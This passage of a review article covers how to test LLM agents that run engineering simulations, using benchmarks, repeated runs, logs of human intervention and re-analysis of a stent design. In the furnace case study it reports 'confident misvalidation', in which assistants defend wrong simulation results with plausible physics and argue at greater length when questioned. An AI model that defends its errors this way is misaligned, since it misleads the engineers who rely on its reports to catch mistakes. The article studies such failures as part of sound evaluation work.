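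The plan is designed to find failures, not to estimate how often they will happen. It gives rare and common jobs similar weight, so its success rate could be far from what a client would see. To estimate the client's rate, the developer should draw briefs at random from real work. Even then, twelve briefs without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 22%.

### Five ways to vary a flow problem

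*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExtFoamBench, a benchmark with ten families of flow simulation problems, including an airfoil, a car, a pump and a collapsing bubble. Each family has a baseline task and nine variants. A variant may change the operating conditions, the geometry and mesh, the physical models, the numerical settings or the workflow. In one workflow variant, the agent has to stop a calculation, restart it and compare the result with an uninterrupted run.

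Most variants change one main thing at a time, so the benchmark gives less evidence about combinations than a pairwise plan would. Three of the airfoil tasks raise the speed at zero angle, and three others change the angle at a fixed speed, but none varies both.

Yin and colleagues fixed the criteria before the test and kept every task in the total, including those that timed out. They scored three things separately:

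- Completion means that the whole prescribed workflow ran.
- Numerical soundness covers problems such as impossible values, a bad mesh or a failure to conserve mass.
- The requested quantity, such as the drag coefficient, must fall within a set distance of a reference result. For the baseline airfoil, this is generally 5%.

A task is accepted only if it passes all three, and missing evidence counts against it. All four agents ran on the same small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

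| Agent | Completed | Numerically sound | Requested quantity correct | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 27 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The best agent, EasyFoam, completed 72 of the 100 tasks, but Yin and colleagues accepted only 6 of its results. Doubling the permitted errors made little difference, raising EasyFoam's total to 9 and leaving the other agents at zero. EasyFoam produced 56 results that were numerically sound but failed on the requested quantity. In 51 of these, it reported the quantity but got at least one value wrong.

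Ranking agents by the number of cases they complete can put them in the wrong order. Foam-Agent completed 75 of the 126 cases in FoamBench, the OpenFOAM part of CFDLLMBench, and ChatCFD completed 44. But Yin and colleagues accepted 5 of Foam-Agent's results and 21 of ChatCFD's.

Stronger models would probably score higher on all these tasks. The comparison may also favour EasyFoam, because its developers built the benchmark and adapted the other agents to a newer version of OpenFOAM.

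To check their scoring program, Yin and colleagues changed the physics in one reference case from each family. They reversed gravity for a rising bubble, for example, and halved the flow into a pump. The program rejected all ten altered cases and accepted all 30 valid ones. These were large errors, though, so the test doesn't measure how well the program catches small ones.

### The same agents in other people's tests

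Three of these agents had scored far higher in their own developers' tests. *MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used eight tasks, *ChatCFD* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 315 cases, and *Foam-Agent* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) used 110. The table compares completion rates only.

| Agent | Developers' own test | Fan and colleagues' 315 cases | FoamBench, run by Yin and colleagues | ExtFoamBench |
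|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM | 85% | 6.2% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Foam-Agent | 88.2% | 42.3% | 59.5% | 27% |
| ChatCFD | 82.1% | Own test | 34.9% | 13% |

These tests used different LLMs, software versions and limits on repairs, and Yin and colleagues ran a later version of MetaOpenFOAM. Researchers also have less reason to spend time getting a rival's agent to work well. The table therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from the cases and how much from the set-up. But a buyer's set-up will also differ from the developer's, so the drop is relevant either way.

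### Cases that the agent has seen before

OpenFOAM comes with public tutorials, which LLMs have probably seen in training. Many agents also keep the tutorials in a library and look up a similar one for each job. If the test cases come from the same tutorials, the score partly measures how well the agent can copy.

Fan and colleagues took 205 cases from the tutorials and the OpenFOAM wiki, excluding those that needed complex meshing. They made another 110 by changing settings in 11 of these cases. ChatCFD's library also comes from the tutorials. When they removed its templates and tested ChatCFD on a fifth of the benchmark cases, accuracy fell to 48%. *CFDagent* (2025) warns that agents with hand-picked case libraries may do worse on unfamiliar flows.

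Fan and colleagues' harder tests give this warning some support. They asked ChatCFD to reproduce a published airfoil simulation with four different turbulence models, ten times each. Depending on the turbulence model, it matched the required set-up exactly in 4, 3, 2 or 1 of the ten runs. The turbulence model with the lowest score appears in only one tutorial, while each of the others appears in at least 28. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but runs with the rare model also needed nearly four times as many rounds of repair.

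Copying a tutorial can also bring in unwanted settings. One of Yin and colleagues' tasks specified 500 iterations, but EasyFoam's case included a rule from the tutorial that ends a run once it has converged, so the solver stopped at 145 and reported no error. A version of the agent without repairs detected the rule but left it in place, while the full version removed it and passed.

FoamBench, by Somasekharan and colleagues, includes 16 advanced cases that experts deliberately made unlike the tutorials. The agent has to build the geometry and mesh itself, and may have to choose a turbulence model. In their test, Foam-Agent succeeded on 25% of the advanced cases, compared with 34% of the basic ones. In one advanced case, the brief gave the positions of two square obstacles, but the agent built the wrong shape.

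Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*, later tested an agent called FlamePilot on the same 16 cases. All 16 ran, but only 7 succeeded (43.8%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 67%. FlamePilot could also search the OpenFOAM tutorials, though these contained no close match to the test cases.

Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the scoring, which compares the flow with the reference point by point. Small differences in the mesh or boundaries can then produce large errors, and they judged some of FlamePilot's meshes to be better than the reference. They have a point, because two correct simulations of an obstacle that sheds swirls can be out of step and disagree almost everywhere behind it. However, they inspected the cases themselves after seeing the scores, and they confirmed only that the flows looked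 physically plausible, which is also true of many silent errors. Comparing a quantity such as average drag would be a fairer test.

The unfamiliar cases are also harder, so these results don't prove that memorised tutorials explain the gap. A cleaner test changes the details of a familiar case while keeping the difficulty about the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with their lab's 20 projects. They changed numbers and materials in the brief, updated the expert's answer to match, and checked whether the LLM's first design followed the new brief. Six models got 93 to 98% of the details right across the original and altered briefs. So at least on these tasks, the models mostly followed the brief instead of reproducing a known design.

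### Choosing cases or runs after seeing the results

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an agent improves when it can look up records of earlier failures. They chose 16 tasks that the agent had solved without these records, but only after more than one round of design. With the records, it solved 10 of the 16 in the first round.

The comparison overstates the benefit, because every task was one the agent had just failed in the first round. LLM output varies from run to run, so trying again without the records would probably have solved some of them. If the agent had an even chance on each task, such a rerun would solve about 8 of the 16. Zhang and colleagues state that the baseline is zero "by construction", but a fair comparison needs a fresh run without the records.

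Their count of failures also excludes failed rounds if a later round succeeds. Each task allows up to five rounds, and in the 16 tasks, later rounds often succeeded after earlier failures. Across five models, the code-writing agent ended 50 of 260 tasks with a coding or file error, while the fixed workflow ended none that way. These figures describe only how unsuccessful tasks ended, so the code-writing agent may have made many more such errors and repaired them. A user who sees only the final design may not mind, but someone estimating cost or first-time success would want the full count.

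Developers can also run the same case several times and report only the best result. Fan and colleagues ran a nozzle simulation from a published paper ten times, and ChatCFD matched the required set-up in three. At that success rate, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct simulation. Fan and colleagues properly report all ten runs, but the "60–80% end-to-end success" in their conclusion counts runs that completed ten solver steps. The share of runs with the right set-up was 30 to 40%.

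Developers can fairly pick the best version of an agent during development if the final score comes from new tasks. Yin and colleagues generated several revisions of EasyFoam's written instructions and chose among them using small sets of validation tasks. They then tested the final version on 57 new tasks, and the number of accepted results rose from 18 to 27. The new tasks came from the same families of problems, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of flow.

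### Thirty runs of one workflow

Park and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in Paimon, their system for simulating atoms. They asked it to calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid, and ran the full simulation 30 times, ten for each of three solvents. Apart from the solvent, the wording and procedure were essentially the same.

Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had harmless errors and four had silent errors. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of silent errors is roughly 5 to 30%. A simpler version that used one LLM agent for all the work passed 17 of 30 runs and made silent errors in 12.

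Several of the differences came from one borderline decision. The written procedure required a longer simulation if the data did not fit a straight line well enough. Three runs with no errors extended the simulation, three others reported the result with a warning, and one reported it without a warning. The agent cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation, so this single word may have affected its decision.

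Repeated runs also help distinguish erratic agents from agents that are consistently wrong. Park and colleagues had a basic version of one agent write 100 simulation scripts for each of several tasks. On one task, 42 scripts were correct, but on another only one was, because the agent kept choosing the same wrong option for measuring how far the ions had moved. Someone who checked only whether the answers agreed would have judged the agent more reliable on the second task.

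### Faulty and impossible briefs

To test whether an agent knows when to stop and ask, developers can plant known faults in its inputs (seeded faults) or give it a brief that no design can meet. For example, a brief could ask for Xu and colleagues' wing to have a 1 mm aluminium skin and weigh less than 60 g, when the skin alone weighs about 110 g by the hand calculation above. The agent should point out the conflict, and a finished design would count as a failure.

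A test that includes faulty briefs should also include a corrected version of each one, because otherwise an agent that refuses every job would get a perfect score. The test should report how many faulty briefs the agent catches and how many sound ones it wrongly rejects.

Planted faults should also resemble the ones that cause trouble in practice. When Fan and colleagues looked at simulations that ran but had the wrong physics, they traced 60% of the problems to boundary conditions, starting conditions and the initial placement of fluids. These mistakes rarely stop the solver. A misspelled keyword is easier to plant, but the solver will usually report it. The errors Cui and colleagues planted were also of kinds that their system's checks already look for.

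Even broad benchmarks tend to leave out cases where the agent should stop. EasyFoam has a sensible rule to stop if an important assumption is unresolved, but every brief in Yin and colleagues' tests contains enough information to proceed, so their results don't show whether the agent follows it. Upadhyay and Reinhart ran one small test of this kind with three invalid prompts, which their system reworked instead of rejecting.

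### When one simulation takes twelve hours

This much testing can be slow and expensive. One of Park and colleagues' simulations takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so 300 full runs would occupy one GPU for 150 days. Zhang and colleagues ran each task only once per model and configuration because of the cost.

For many design problems, testing takes modest computing time and money. EasyFoam took an average of 45 minutes and $0.34 in LLM fees per ExtFoamBench task, so running all 100 tasks takes about 76 hours and $34. Preparing the reference results probably costs more, since it takes expert time. Pairwise testing also helps with slow simulations, since twelve cases at twelve hours each would take six days on one GPU.

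Park and colleagues split the workflow into five stages and checked the agent's work at the end of each. If the work passed, they gave the agent a stored result so it could continue without running the long simulation. This allowed them to run 300 tests of each of four versions. The success rate rose from 29.7% for the basic version to 74.7% for the version with all the added checks and records, and to 90% when they also let the LLMs reason for longer.

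Staged tests can miss problems that depend on the results of a real run. Eight of the 30 full simulations had errors, and the staged checks covered only four of these errors. The other four came from the borderline fit, which never arose with the stored results. A sensible compromise is to run hundreds of staged tests and a few dozen full ones.

Quicker substitutes for the full simulation, such as a short run or one on a coarse mesh, can also expose many mistakes. Fan and colleagues stopped their simulations from published papers after ten steps, which was enough to check the solver, turbulence model and boundary conditions against the paper. Park and colleagues had an LLM check simulation scripts against a list of requirements without running them. Its verdicts matched human experts' on all 50 scripts that both examined. These methods mainly test the set-up, so developers still need some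 full runs to check the final numbers.

A developer who can't run broad tests can make a narrower claim. Park and colleagues do this by stating that their results do not establish reliability for other materials or properties. Xu and colleagues could similarly have claimed that their code builds and solves aluminium wings of one profile, with two or three spars and ribs, within stated thickness limits. An engineer could use that claim if the harness rejects jobs outside those limits. Developers can check that it does by submitting briefs just outside the limits, such as a four-spar wing or a 3.5 mm skin. These tests need little computing time because the agent should refuse before any simulation starts.

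## Records of human intervention

Xu and colleagues claim no manual interventions, but they don't count their own work designing the wing case and reviewing the results. Another developer might well count both, so the claim means little without a definition of "intervention".

An intervention here is anything a person does before, during or after a run that shapes, permits or selects what the system delivers. By this definition, every design agent needs some intervention, because someone has to write the brief. A buyer needs to know how much people did, when they did it, and what would have happened without the intervention.

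### Before, during and after a run

Before a run, people may write the geometry model, the simulation set-up, the prompts, the knowledge base and the limits on each dimension. The human set-up in the stent project was preparation of this kind. Such preparation isn't a defect, since one good template can serve a thousand designs, but a buyer with a different product has to pay for it again.

During a run, people answer questions, add prompts, restart crashed programs, edit files and give approvals. These interventions differ a lot in importance. Remarking that a load looks low may save the design, while restarting a solver after a power cut adds nothing to it.

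After a run, people inspect the results, repair them and choose which to report, as the human inspectors in Agent4FreeFem did. Choosing is easy to leave out of a record because nobody changes the design. If an agent produces three brackets and an engineer sends the client the only good one, the client sees one success and no failures.

A developer can therefore reach zero interventions during a run by doing more work before and after it.

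### What to record

A useful log lists who acted, when, on what information, and whether the result would have been wrong otherwise. Here is an invented log for the bracket project from the first section:

| When | Who | Action | Information used | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Developer | Writes the code that draws the bracket | Earlier brackets | No design |
| Before | Client's engineer | Sets a minimum thickness | What the workshop can make | A bracket too thin to make |
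| During | Operator | Restarts the solver after a licence fault | Error message | Late but correct |
| During | Client's engineer | Approves the loads | One-page summary | No change |
| After | Client's engineer | Corrects 90 N to 900 N in two cases | Solver input files and the brief | Stresses ten times too low |
| After | Developer | Picks one of three finished designs | All three results | A heavier bracket |

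A developer could truthfully report that nobody corrected the design during the run, but three of the six actions prevented a missing, unusable or wrong result.

The information column shows why the engineer approved the loads but later had to correct them. The summary listed 900 N, as the brief did, and only the solver's input files showed 90 N. The column also shows which help a buyer could not have given, such as a hint from a developer who has seen the reference answer.

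Recording whether an intervention mattered takes extra work, but the developer can test it by copying the agent's files just before a person steps in, letting the copy continue without help, and checking both results. LLM output varies, so several copies are better than one. If three of five copies end with a wrong design, the intervention probably mattered. The log should also include the hours people spent, because a single entry can represent one click or a week of work.

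### Fewer prompts, more preparation

Chiang and He kept an unusually detailed record of human intervention while building their graphene furnace model. The researcher, who had a background in electrical engineering, worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and separately with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and tried three approaches. The first used a single prompt to request the complete simulation, and never produced one that converged. The second split the work into six stages, from the temperature field to the chemical reaction on the copper foil, and set a numerical check for each stage before it began. The third added four instructions taken from published research.

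| | GPT, no literature | GPT, with literature | Claude, no literature | Claude, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts, stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Conversation turns | 103 | about 24 | 35 | 40–45 |
| Major corrections by the researcher | 12 | 4–5 | 12 | 5–6 |
| Simulations that converged on the first run | 52% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

Without the literature, GPT needed 13 prompts for the first five stages and Claude needed 5. GPT needed five of those prompts for the stage that combined heat and flow, where it began with an approximation meant for small density changes even though the gas warms by 970 K. Over the whole project, however, both assistants needed 12 major corrections each. Claude therefore needed less help than GPT only when help is measured in prompts.

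Instructions drawn from the literature cut the number of prompts GPT needed for stage 6 from 23 to 2, but part of the human work moved to finding the papers and writing those instructions. Chiang and He acknowledge that prompt counts leave out reading and calculation. One instruction gave the correct form of a gas transport equation that both assistants had got wrong without it. Over all six stages, GPT's prompts fell by 75%, while the researcher's time at the keyboard fell by about 40%, from 7 hours to 4.2. With Claude, the number of prompts fell but the number of conversation turns rose.

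With the literature available, every simulation converged on its first run, so a recovery loop would have had nothing to repair. The researcher still had to make four to six major corrections.

Chiang and He sort the failures into eight classes:

- wrong geometry, such as swapped axes
- missing physics
- commands that the simulation software does not accept
- the wrong form of an equation
- wrong units or values
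- numerical instability
- broken links between parts of the model
- "confident misvalidation", in which the assistant defends a wrong result with plausible physics.

Confident misvalidation occurred in three of the four staged projects, including both that used the literature.

The silent numerical error that lasted longest was the wrong gas speed at the furnace inlet, which GPT introduced in stage 3. The correct value of 3.45 metres per second can be calculated in a few lines from the gas supply, pressure, temperature and tube width. GPT probably used the furnace temperature of 1,273 K instead of the inlet's 300 K, which gives its figure of 14.6. The check for that stage required the gas in the middle of the tube to move at twice the inlet speed, which a simulation can satisfy with any inlet speed. The check itself may also have been wrong, because a factor of two is right for a round tube,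 which some early versions modelled, but it should be 1.5 for the flat channel in the final models.

Even the duration of this error depends on how the prompts are numbered. Chiang and He report that it lasted thirteen prompts and was discovered at "Stage 6, Prompt 16". These figures agree if prompt numbers run from the start of the project, but if numbering restarts at each stage, the error lasted more than twenty prompts.

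This is the experience of one researcher, who also classified the failures. The GPT version also changed partway through. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which of the two assistants needs less supervision, but the errors are well documented.

### Two styles of supervision at an engine maker

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) reports a test of an agent on realistic work at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine parts that employs Pradas-Gómez. The engine manufacturer had supplied new loads for the structure at the rear of the turbine. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had to turn these loads into input files for a stress analysis. The part's shape, the mesh and the method of analysis stayed the same.

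The new data differed from the previous delivery in four ways. The file format had changed, which would stop an ordinary script, and the points where the loads act had new names, which would make the stress analysis fail. The other two changes could cause silent errors. The units were now imperial, and the manufacturer wanted every force in one direction multiplied by 1.04. If pounds-force were read as newtons, the loads would be 4.4 times too small, which an engineer might notice when comparing them with the previous analysis, but a missing 4% would be much harder to spot.

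A raw count of interventions partly measures the supervisor's habits. Two engineers did the same task with the same agent. One was used to agents, approved a seven-step plan and inspected the script and files at the end. The other was new to agents, so they asked for one step at a time and checked each result before continuing. Both ended with the same correct files. The second engineer's log would have far more entries, although the agent did equally well both times.

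Pradas-Gómez and colleagues then ran the agent ten more times without changing the prompt, tools or documents. To pass, a run had to match the reference loads numerically, and an LLM judge had to confirm that the script handled all four changes. All ten runs passed, and a company expert agreed with all the judge's verdicts.

People had done important work before these runs. The task description gave the 1.04 factor. The company's written procedure had gaps that experienced engineers normally filled from memory, and the team added the missing steps while developing the agent and its tests. This also helped the firm, which no longer depends on a few people remembering those steps. But the agent had the improved procedure in all ten successes, and another firm would first have to find and fill the gaps in its own procedure.

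### Whether reviewers catch wrong results

Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% on this task, by the formula in the section on statistics. By the same reasoning, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that showing a 90% pass rate takes 29 straight passes. Because the engineer remains responsible for reviewing the results, they still recommend at least ten runs for deployment, and more for critical or highly autonomous work.

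The study's case for using the agent depends partly on how often the engineer would catch a mistake, which the study did not measure. All the final results that the engineers and the expert reviewed were correct, so the expert's agreement with the judge on ten good runs is no evidence that either would reject a bad one.

If the agent really failed in 26% of runs, the reviewer would have to catch at least 96% of those failures to keep wrong results below 1% of all runs. To demonstrate that catch rate with 95% confidence, the reviewer would have to catch about 75 independent planted errors without a miss. If the agent failed less often, the reviewer could miss a larger share of failures, but someone would still have to measure either the agent's failure rate or the reviewer's catch rate well.

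Reviewers may do worse than they expect because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A reviewer may overlook an error that the machine didn't flag, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Design agents make both mistakes easy because they produce tidy files, smooth plots and fluent explanations. An engineer who has approved fifty correct plans also has less reason to read the next one closely.

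In the furnace project, a wrong result looked convincing because the faulty transport equation made the methane level dip by less than 1% around the copper foil, just where a real reaction would consume methane. When questioned about another suspicious result, Claude only gave longer arguments for it, but the researcher had decided in advance not to accept explanations as evidence.

The checks that worked compared the simulation's results with expected values, so a reviewer could use them without relying on the explanation. With the surface reaction switched off, nothing consumes methane, so its share of the gas should be the same at both ends of the tube. Chiang and He recommend looking for an equation error if that share varies by more than 0.01%. They also recommend estimating by hand how long the foil should take to fill with graphene, then auditing the equations if the simulated foil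 fills more than ten times faster.

Neither study is a controlled test of automation bias. In such a test, engineers would review a mixture of sound analyses and analyses with planted errors, such as a missing load factor or a support on the wrong face. One group would see the agent's explanation and another only the input files and results. The experimenters would record how many errors each group caught, how many sound analyses it rejected and how long it took. A third group would do the analyses by hand, to show whether reviewing is any better than doing the work. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues propose a related experiment comparing engineers' accuracy, speed and confidence with and without an agent.

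They also worry about how supervising agents affects engineers. Early experience in software engineering suggests to them that the work can become intense and unfulfilling, and engineers who stop doing routine analysis may lose the skills they need to judge it. The engineer who went step by step is a more hopeful example, having learned the task while supervising.

### Approval checkpoints in commercial software

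Synopsys sells software for designing chips and, since it acquired Ansys, for simulating physical products. In July 2026, it announced "fully autonomous" agents for checking chip designs and for simulating how electronic devices cool (Synopsys, 2026). Its later AgentEngineer range also covers meshing, gas turbine combustion and electromagnetic interference.

Synopsys rates these agents at Level 5, the top of its own scale, but Anand Thiruvengadam, an executive director at the company, said in Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that people still set the limits and control the "crucial approval checkpoints". This fits the company's original definition of Level 5, which Ghazi (2025), the chief executive, described in *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows* as a change in the engineer's role from making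 decisions to validating them. Ghazi insisted that engineers "must always be in the loop", but also compared the scale with the levels used for driver assistance. A Level 5 car needs no human driver, so a buyer who takes the comparison literally will expect too much.

Keeping human approvals is sensible, and Synopsys' *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer* advises human review wherever mistakes are costly. Synopsys also suggests that customers reduce intervention as their confidence grows, but it is hard to know what an approval contributes. A hundred approvals without a correction may mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped looking, and the log would be the same either way. Planting a few errors before the checkpoint would help distinguish the two.

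Faster agents also put more pressure on the people who approve their work. Synopsys reports that its verification agent reaches a validated design up to 50 times faster than its conventional workflow, but doesn't specify how much time people spent on approvals. In a hypothetical 240-hour job that includes 24 hours of human review, an agent that did the other work 50 times faster would cut the total to about 28 hours. Review would then take up 85% of the job, so a manager who wanted to save more time would look there first.

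### The precedent of self-driving tests

Self-driving cars are a useful precedent because California has required their developers to report interventions since 2014. Companies testing on public roads had to report each "disengagement", when the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

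The department that runs the scheme warns that the reports are not designed for ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement. They leave out simulations, private roads, tests in other states and services operating under a deployment permit. A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its drivers to take over early, can look worse than one that does neither.

In 2026, the state replaced these reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures. For tests with a safety driver, companies must now report takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably.

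The new measure is more relevant to safety but requires more judgement, since someone has to decide which takeovers followed a failure. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for this measure, partly to avoid burdensome reporting. A similar rule for design agents could miss silent errors, because an agent's software would not detect a malfunction if the agent entered 90 N instead of 900 N. Developers would do better to keep the full log and label the serious cases than to record only the serious cases.

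Google's early self-driving car tests show how to label interventions. Its drivers took over for safety reasons 69 times in the period covered by its first report, and Google then simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. Electrek reported that the car would have hit something in 13 of the 69 cases, and that the software would have been at fault in 10 of those, including two involving traffic cones. By Google's own simulation, then, most of the takeovers were precautionary.

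The simulated collisions also give a clearer trend than the raw count. *Google releases detailed intervention rates* quotes the project's head of engineering as reporting 8 in about 53,000 miles in late 2014 and 5 in about 370,000 miles in 2015. The rate improved from one per 6,600 miles to one per 74,000, though both counts are small. Developers of design agents can make the same comparison more easily, because a copy of an agent can carry on with the same files and software, whereas Google had to simulate how other road users would react.

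Driverless cars still have people monitoring them remotely. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes a state bill that would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor. A firm running design agents must similarly decide how many projects one engineer can properly supervise.

### When an agent should ask for help

Human intervention can hide an agent's unreliability. Both furnace models built without the literature eventually produced a working simulation, so a report of only the final results would show two successes in two projects and omit 24 major corrections. A buyer with no one to make those corrections would get very different results.

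Treating every intervention as a failure would reward agents that never ask for help. In an invented example, two agents each receive 100 tasks. The first never asks for help and delivers 92 correct designs and 8 wrong ones. The second would get 10 wrong if left alone, but it asks an engineer about 15 tasks, including 7 of those 10. If the engineer resolves all 15 correctly, the second agent delivers 3 wrong designs.

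The first agent succeeds without help more often, 92% to 82%, but the second clearly delivers fewer wrong designs. However, 8 of the second agent's 15 questions were unnecessary. At ten minutes each, the 15 questions take two and a half hours, or about 21 minutes for each wrong design prevented. That time is well spent if a wrong design means a scrapped mould, but perhaps not if it means a flawed rough sketch.

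The timing of a question also matters. Asking which way a load acts takes a minute before the first simulation, but if the agent asks after an optimiser has used the wrong direction for 400 designs, the work has to start again. A question is only useful if the person has enough information to answer it. An engineer asked "Approve the loads?" may simply say yes, so it is better to ask "The brief gives 900 N but the drawing gives 90 N, which is right?"

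Developers can test this behaviour with faulty briefs like those in the previous section. In Pradas-Gómez and colleagues' system, the LLM itself decides when to return control to the engineer, for example when critical information is missing. Their test case contained all the information the agent needed, so it could not show whether the agent would detect missing information.

A fixed limit on retries, like those in the systems by Xu and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, is easier to check. Commercial buyers have less information. Tom's Hardware reported that no vendor had yet described when its agents stop retrying or hand a problem to an engineer.

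## Independent re-analysis and third-party approval of single designs

An engineer who doubts an agent can also examine the design itself. Two 2026 projects allow this, one for a stent and the other for the foundation of a floating wind turbine. A few other teams have built and tested their agents' designs. These checks are much more informative than a count of completed runs, but most cover a single design that the developers chose.

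### A stent redesigned in 15 simulations

A stent is a small tube of zigzag struts that a doctor places in a narrowed vessel and opens with a balloon. Starostina and colleagues studied one made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but tolerates less stretching than the metals in permanent stents. Opening it strains the metal most at its 60 crowns, the bends where the struts turn back. GPT-6 Astra had to lower that strain by changing up to about 1,650 values in the design file. The new design had to open as wide inside as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal.

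A design's score is the 90th percentile of the strains in its 60 crowns, so only six crowns have higher strains. Lower scores are better, and the original stent scored 0.1604. The budget was 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original.

Before the first call to the LLM, Starostina and colleagues fixed the model, prompt, tools, budget, score, limits and the questions the run was meant to answer. A design that failed to build, mesh or solve used up one of the simulations and counted as invalid, so the agent could gain nothing from designs that crashed. Every limit was an absolute value rather than a percentage, because a longer stent shortens by a smaller percentage without being any better. In early trials, two of three answers from the LLM had made the stent longer.

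They also separated development from testing. In the pilot sessions, while they were still building the system, the agent lowered the score by 26%. The clean run then started from the finished system, with nothing from the pilots in the prompt. Its best design scored 0.1085, a 32% reduction, and the LLM fees came to $19.

In the clean run, the harness carried over more from the pilots than the LLM did. During the pilots, the developers had added new kinds of shape change to the design file at the agent's request, and nearly all the values the agent set in the clean run belonged to one of these additions. An agent starting on a new part would not have a design file prepared in this way.

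Starostina and colleagues attribute three quarters of the run's gain to the first round, whose best design scored 24% below the original. But that design shortened by 1.44 mm, more than the 1.36 mm the agent's instructions allowed, so it is valid only under a looser limit that they use to compare methods. The final design meets all their limits.

### Measuring the noise in a score

If someone builds and meshes the same stent twice, the two scores differ slightly because the elements fall in different places. To measure the difference, Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, a change too small to matter. The scores rose by 0.0008 to 0.0031. From this they estimated that a single score scatters by about 0.0015. The difference between two scores scatters by √2 times as much, and they doubled that to get a cautious threshold:

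2 × √2 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.004.

They treat two designs as different only if their scores differ by more than a threshold for meshing noise. The clean run's improvement of 0.052 is 13 times that threshold, so meshing noise cannot explain it, but the agent's last two rounds changed the score by less than the noise.

All four rebuilt designs scored worse than the originals. This is expected because the originals were the best designs of their runs, and the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Rebuilding the best design is an easy way to check for this. The final stent scored 0.1088 when rebuilt, almost the same as before.

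Rebuilding does not measure how much the agent's results vary from run to run. GPT-6 Astra did the clean run only once, and a second run might have ended at 20% or 40%.

### A second model, and an earlier design

The two-hour simulation opens the stent from the shape it was cut in. In practice, someone first squeezes the stent onto the balloon (crimping), which bends the crowns in the opposite direction. Steglich and Besson had already built a fuller model of the original stent that includes crimping, reversed loading and gradual damage to the metal. Steglich, who works at the same institute as several of the study's authors, ran the original and one of the agent's designs through this model, which the agent never saw.

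The design came from the pilot sessions and had scored 25% below the original in the simpler model. The fuller model gave these results:

| Measure | Agent's pilot design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strains | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot, fully opened | 63% lower |
| Stent diameter at which the worst spot begins to fail | 16.1 mm instead of 15.2 mm |
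| Share of the metal past that failure threshold, fully opened | 8.6% instead of 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | About 16% higher |

The design still reduced strain in the re-analysis, but by much less than the agent had reported, and it had drawbacks that the agent's score did not measure. The agent had spread the strain over more of the stent, which lowered the peak but pushed more of the metal past the threshold at which tiny voids start to join up. Some facing crowns also touched when the stent was fully crimped.

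In both designs, the worst spot passes the threshold long before the stent reaches its full diameter of about 23 mm. The fuller model used a different magnesium alloy, one that accumulates damage especially fast, so this may be a harsh test. The result is good evidence that the agent's design is better than the original, but not that either stent is good enough to use. The change of alloy also makes it hard to tell how much of the fall from 25% to 14% comes from crimping.

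Nobody has run the final design through the fuller model. Scaling its 32% in the same proportion would give about 18%, but that is a guess because the final stent has crowns of a different shape and straight sections a fifth longer than the original's. Nobody has made either stent, and the agent wrote that its results were "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

A second model is useful because an optimiser can exploit errors in the first. Starostina and colleagues found an example in a smaller problem, a plate with a hole. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, produced a plate with a peak stress of 95.5 MPa on its own coarse mesh but 109.4 MPa on a finer one. The coarse mesh could not resolve a sharp step that Tosca had created in the edge of the hole. It also underestimated the peak stress in the LLM agents' plates, by 4 to 10%.

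### Was the original stent easy to improve?

A 32% gain would be less impressive if any optimiser could have achieved it, which is a reasonable suspicion because the original stent derives from an openly published research design, not a commercial one. Starostina and colleagues therefore gave the optimiser Tosca the same stent and the same 15 simulations. Tosca lowered the score by 10% by the third simulation and then made no further progress. When it started from a simple fix that the LLM had proposed in a single call, it reached a score 20% below the original.

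Tosca moves the points on the surface of a mesh in small steps, so it can smooth a bend but cannot lengthen the straight sections between bends. The agent could make both changes, and its best design needed them.

The comparison favoured the agent in some ways, because Tosca was set to lower the peak stress rather than the score and was not given the limits on width and shortening. The researchers tried two set-ups that matched the score more closely, and both did worse, but they accept that an expert might well succeed with another. The result is best read as a win over a standard tool at its standard settings.

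### Did the agent use the simulations?

An LLM that knows a lot about stents could improve one without learning much from the simulations. To test this, Starostina and colleagues replayed the clean run up to the end of a round and let the agent continue four times. Two continuations got the real results. The other two got the same numbers shuffled among crowns of the same kind, so the data looked plausible but showed high strain in the wrong places.

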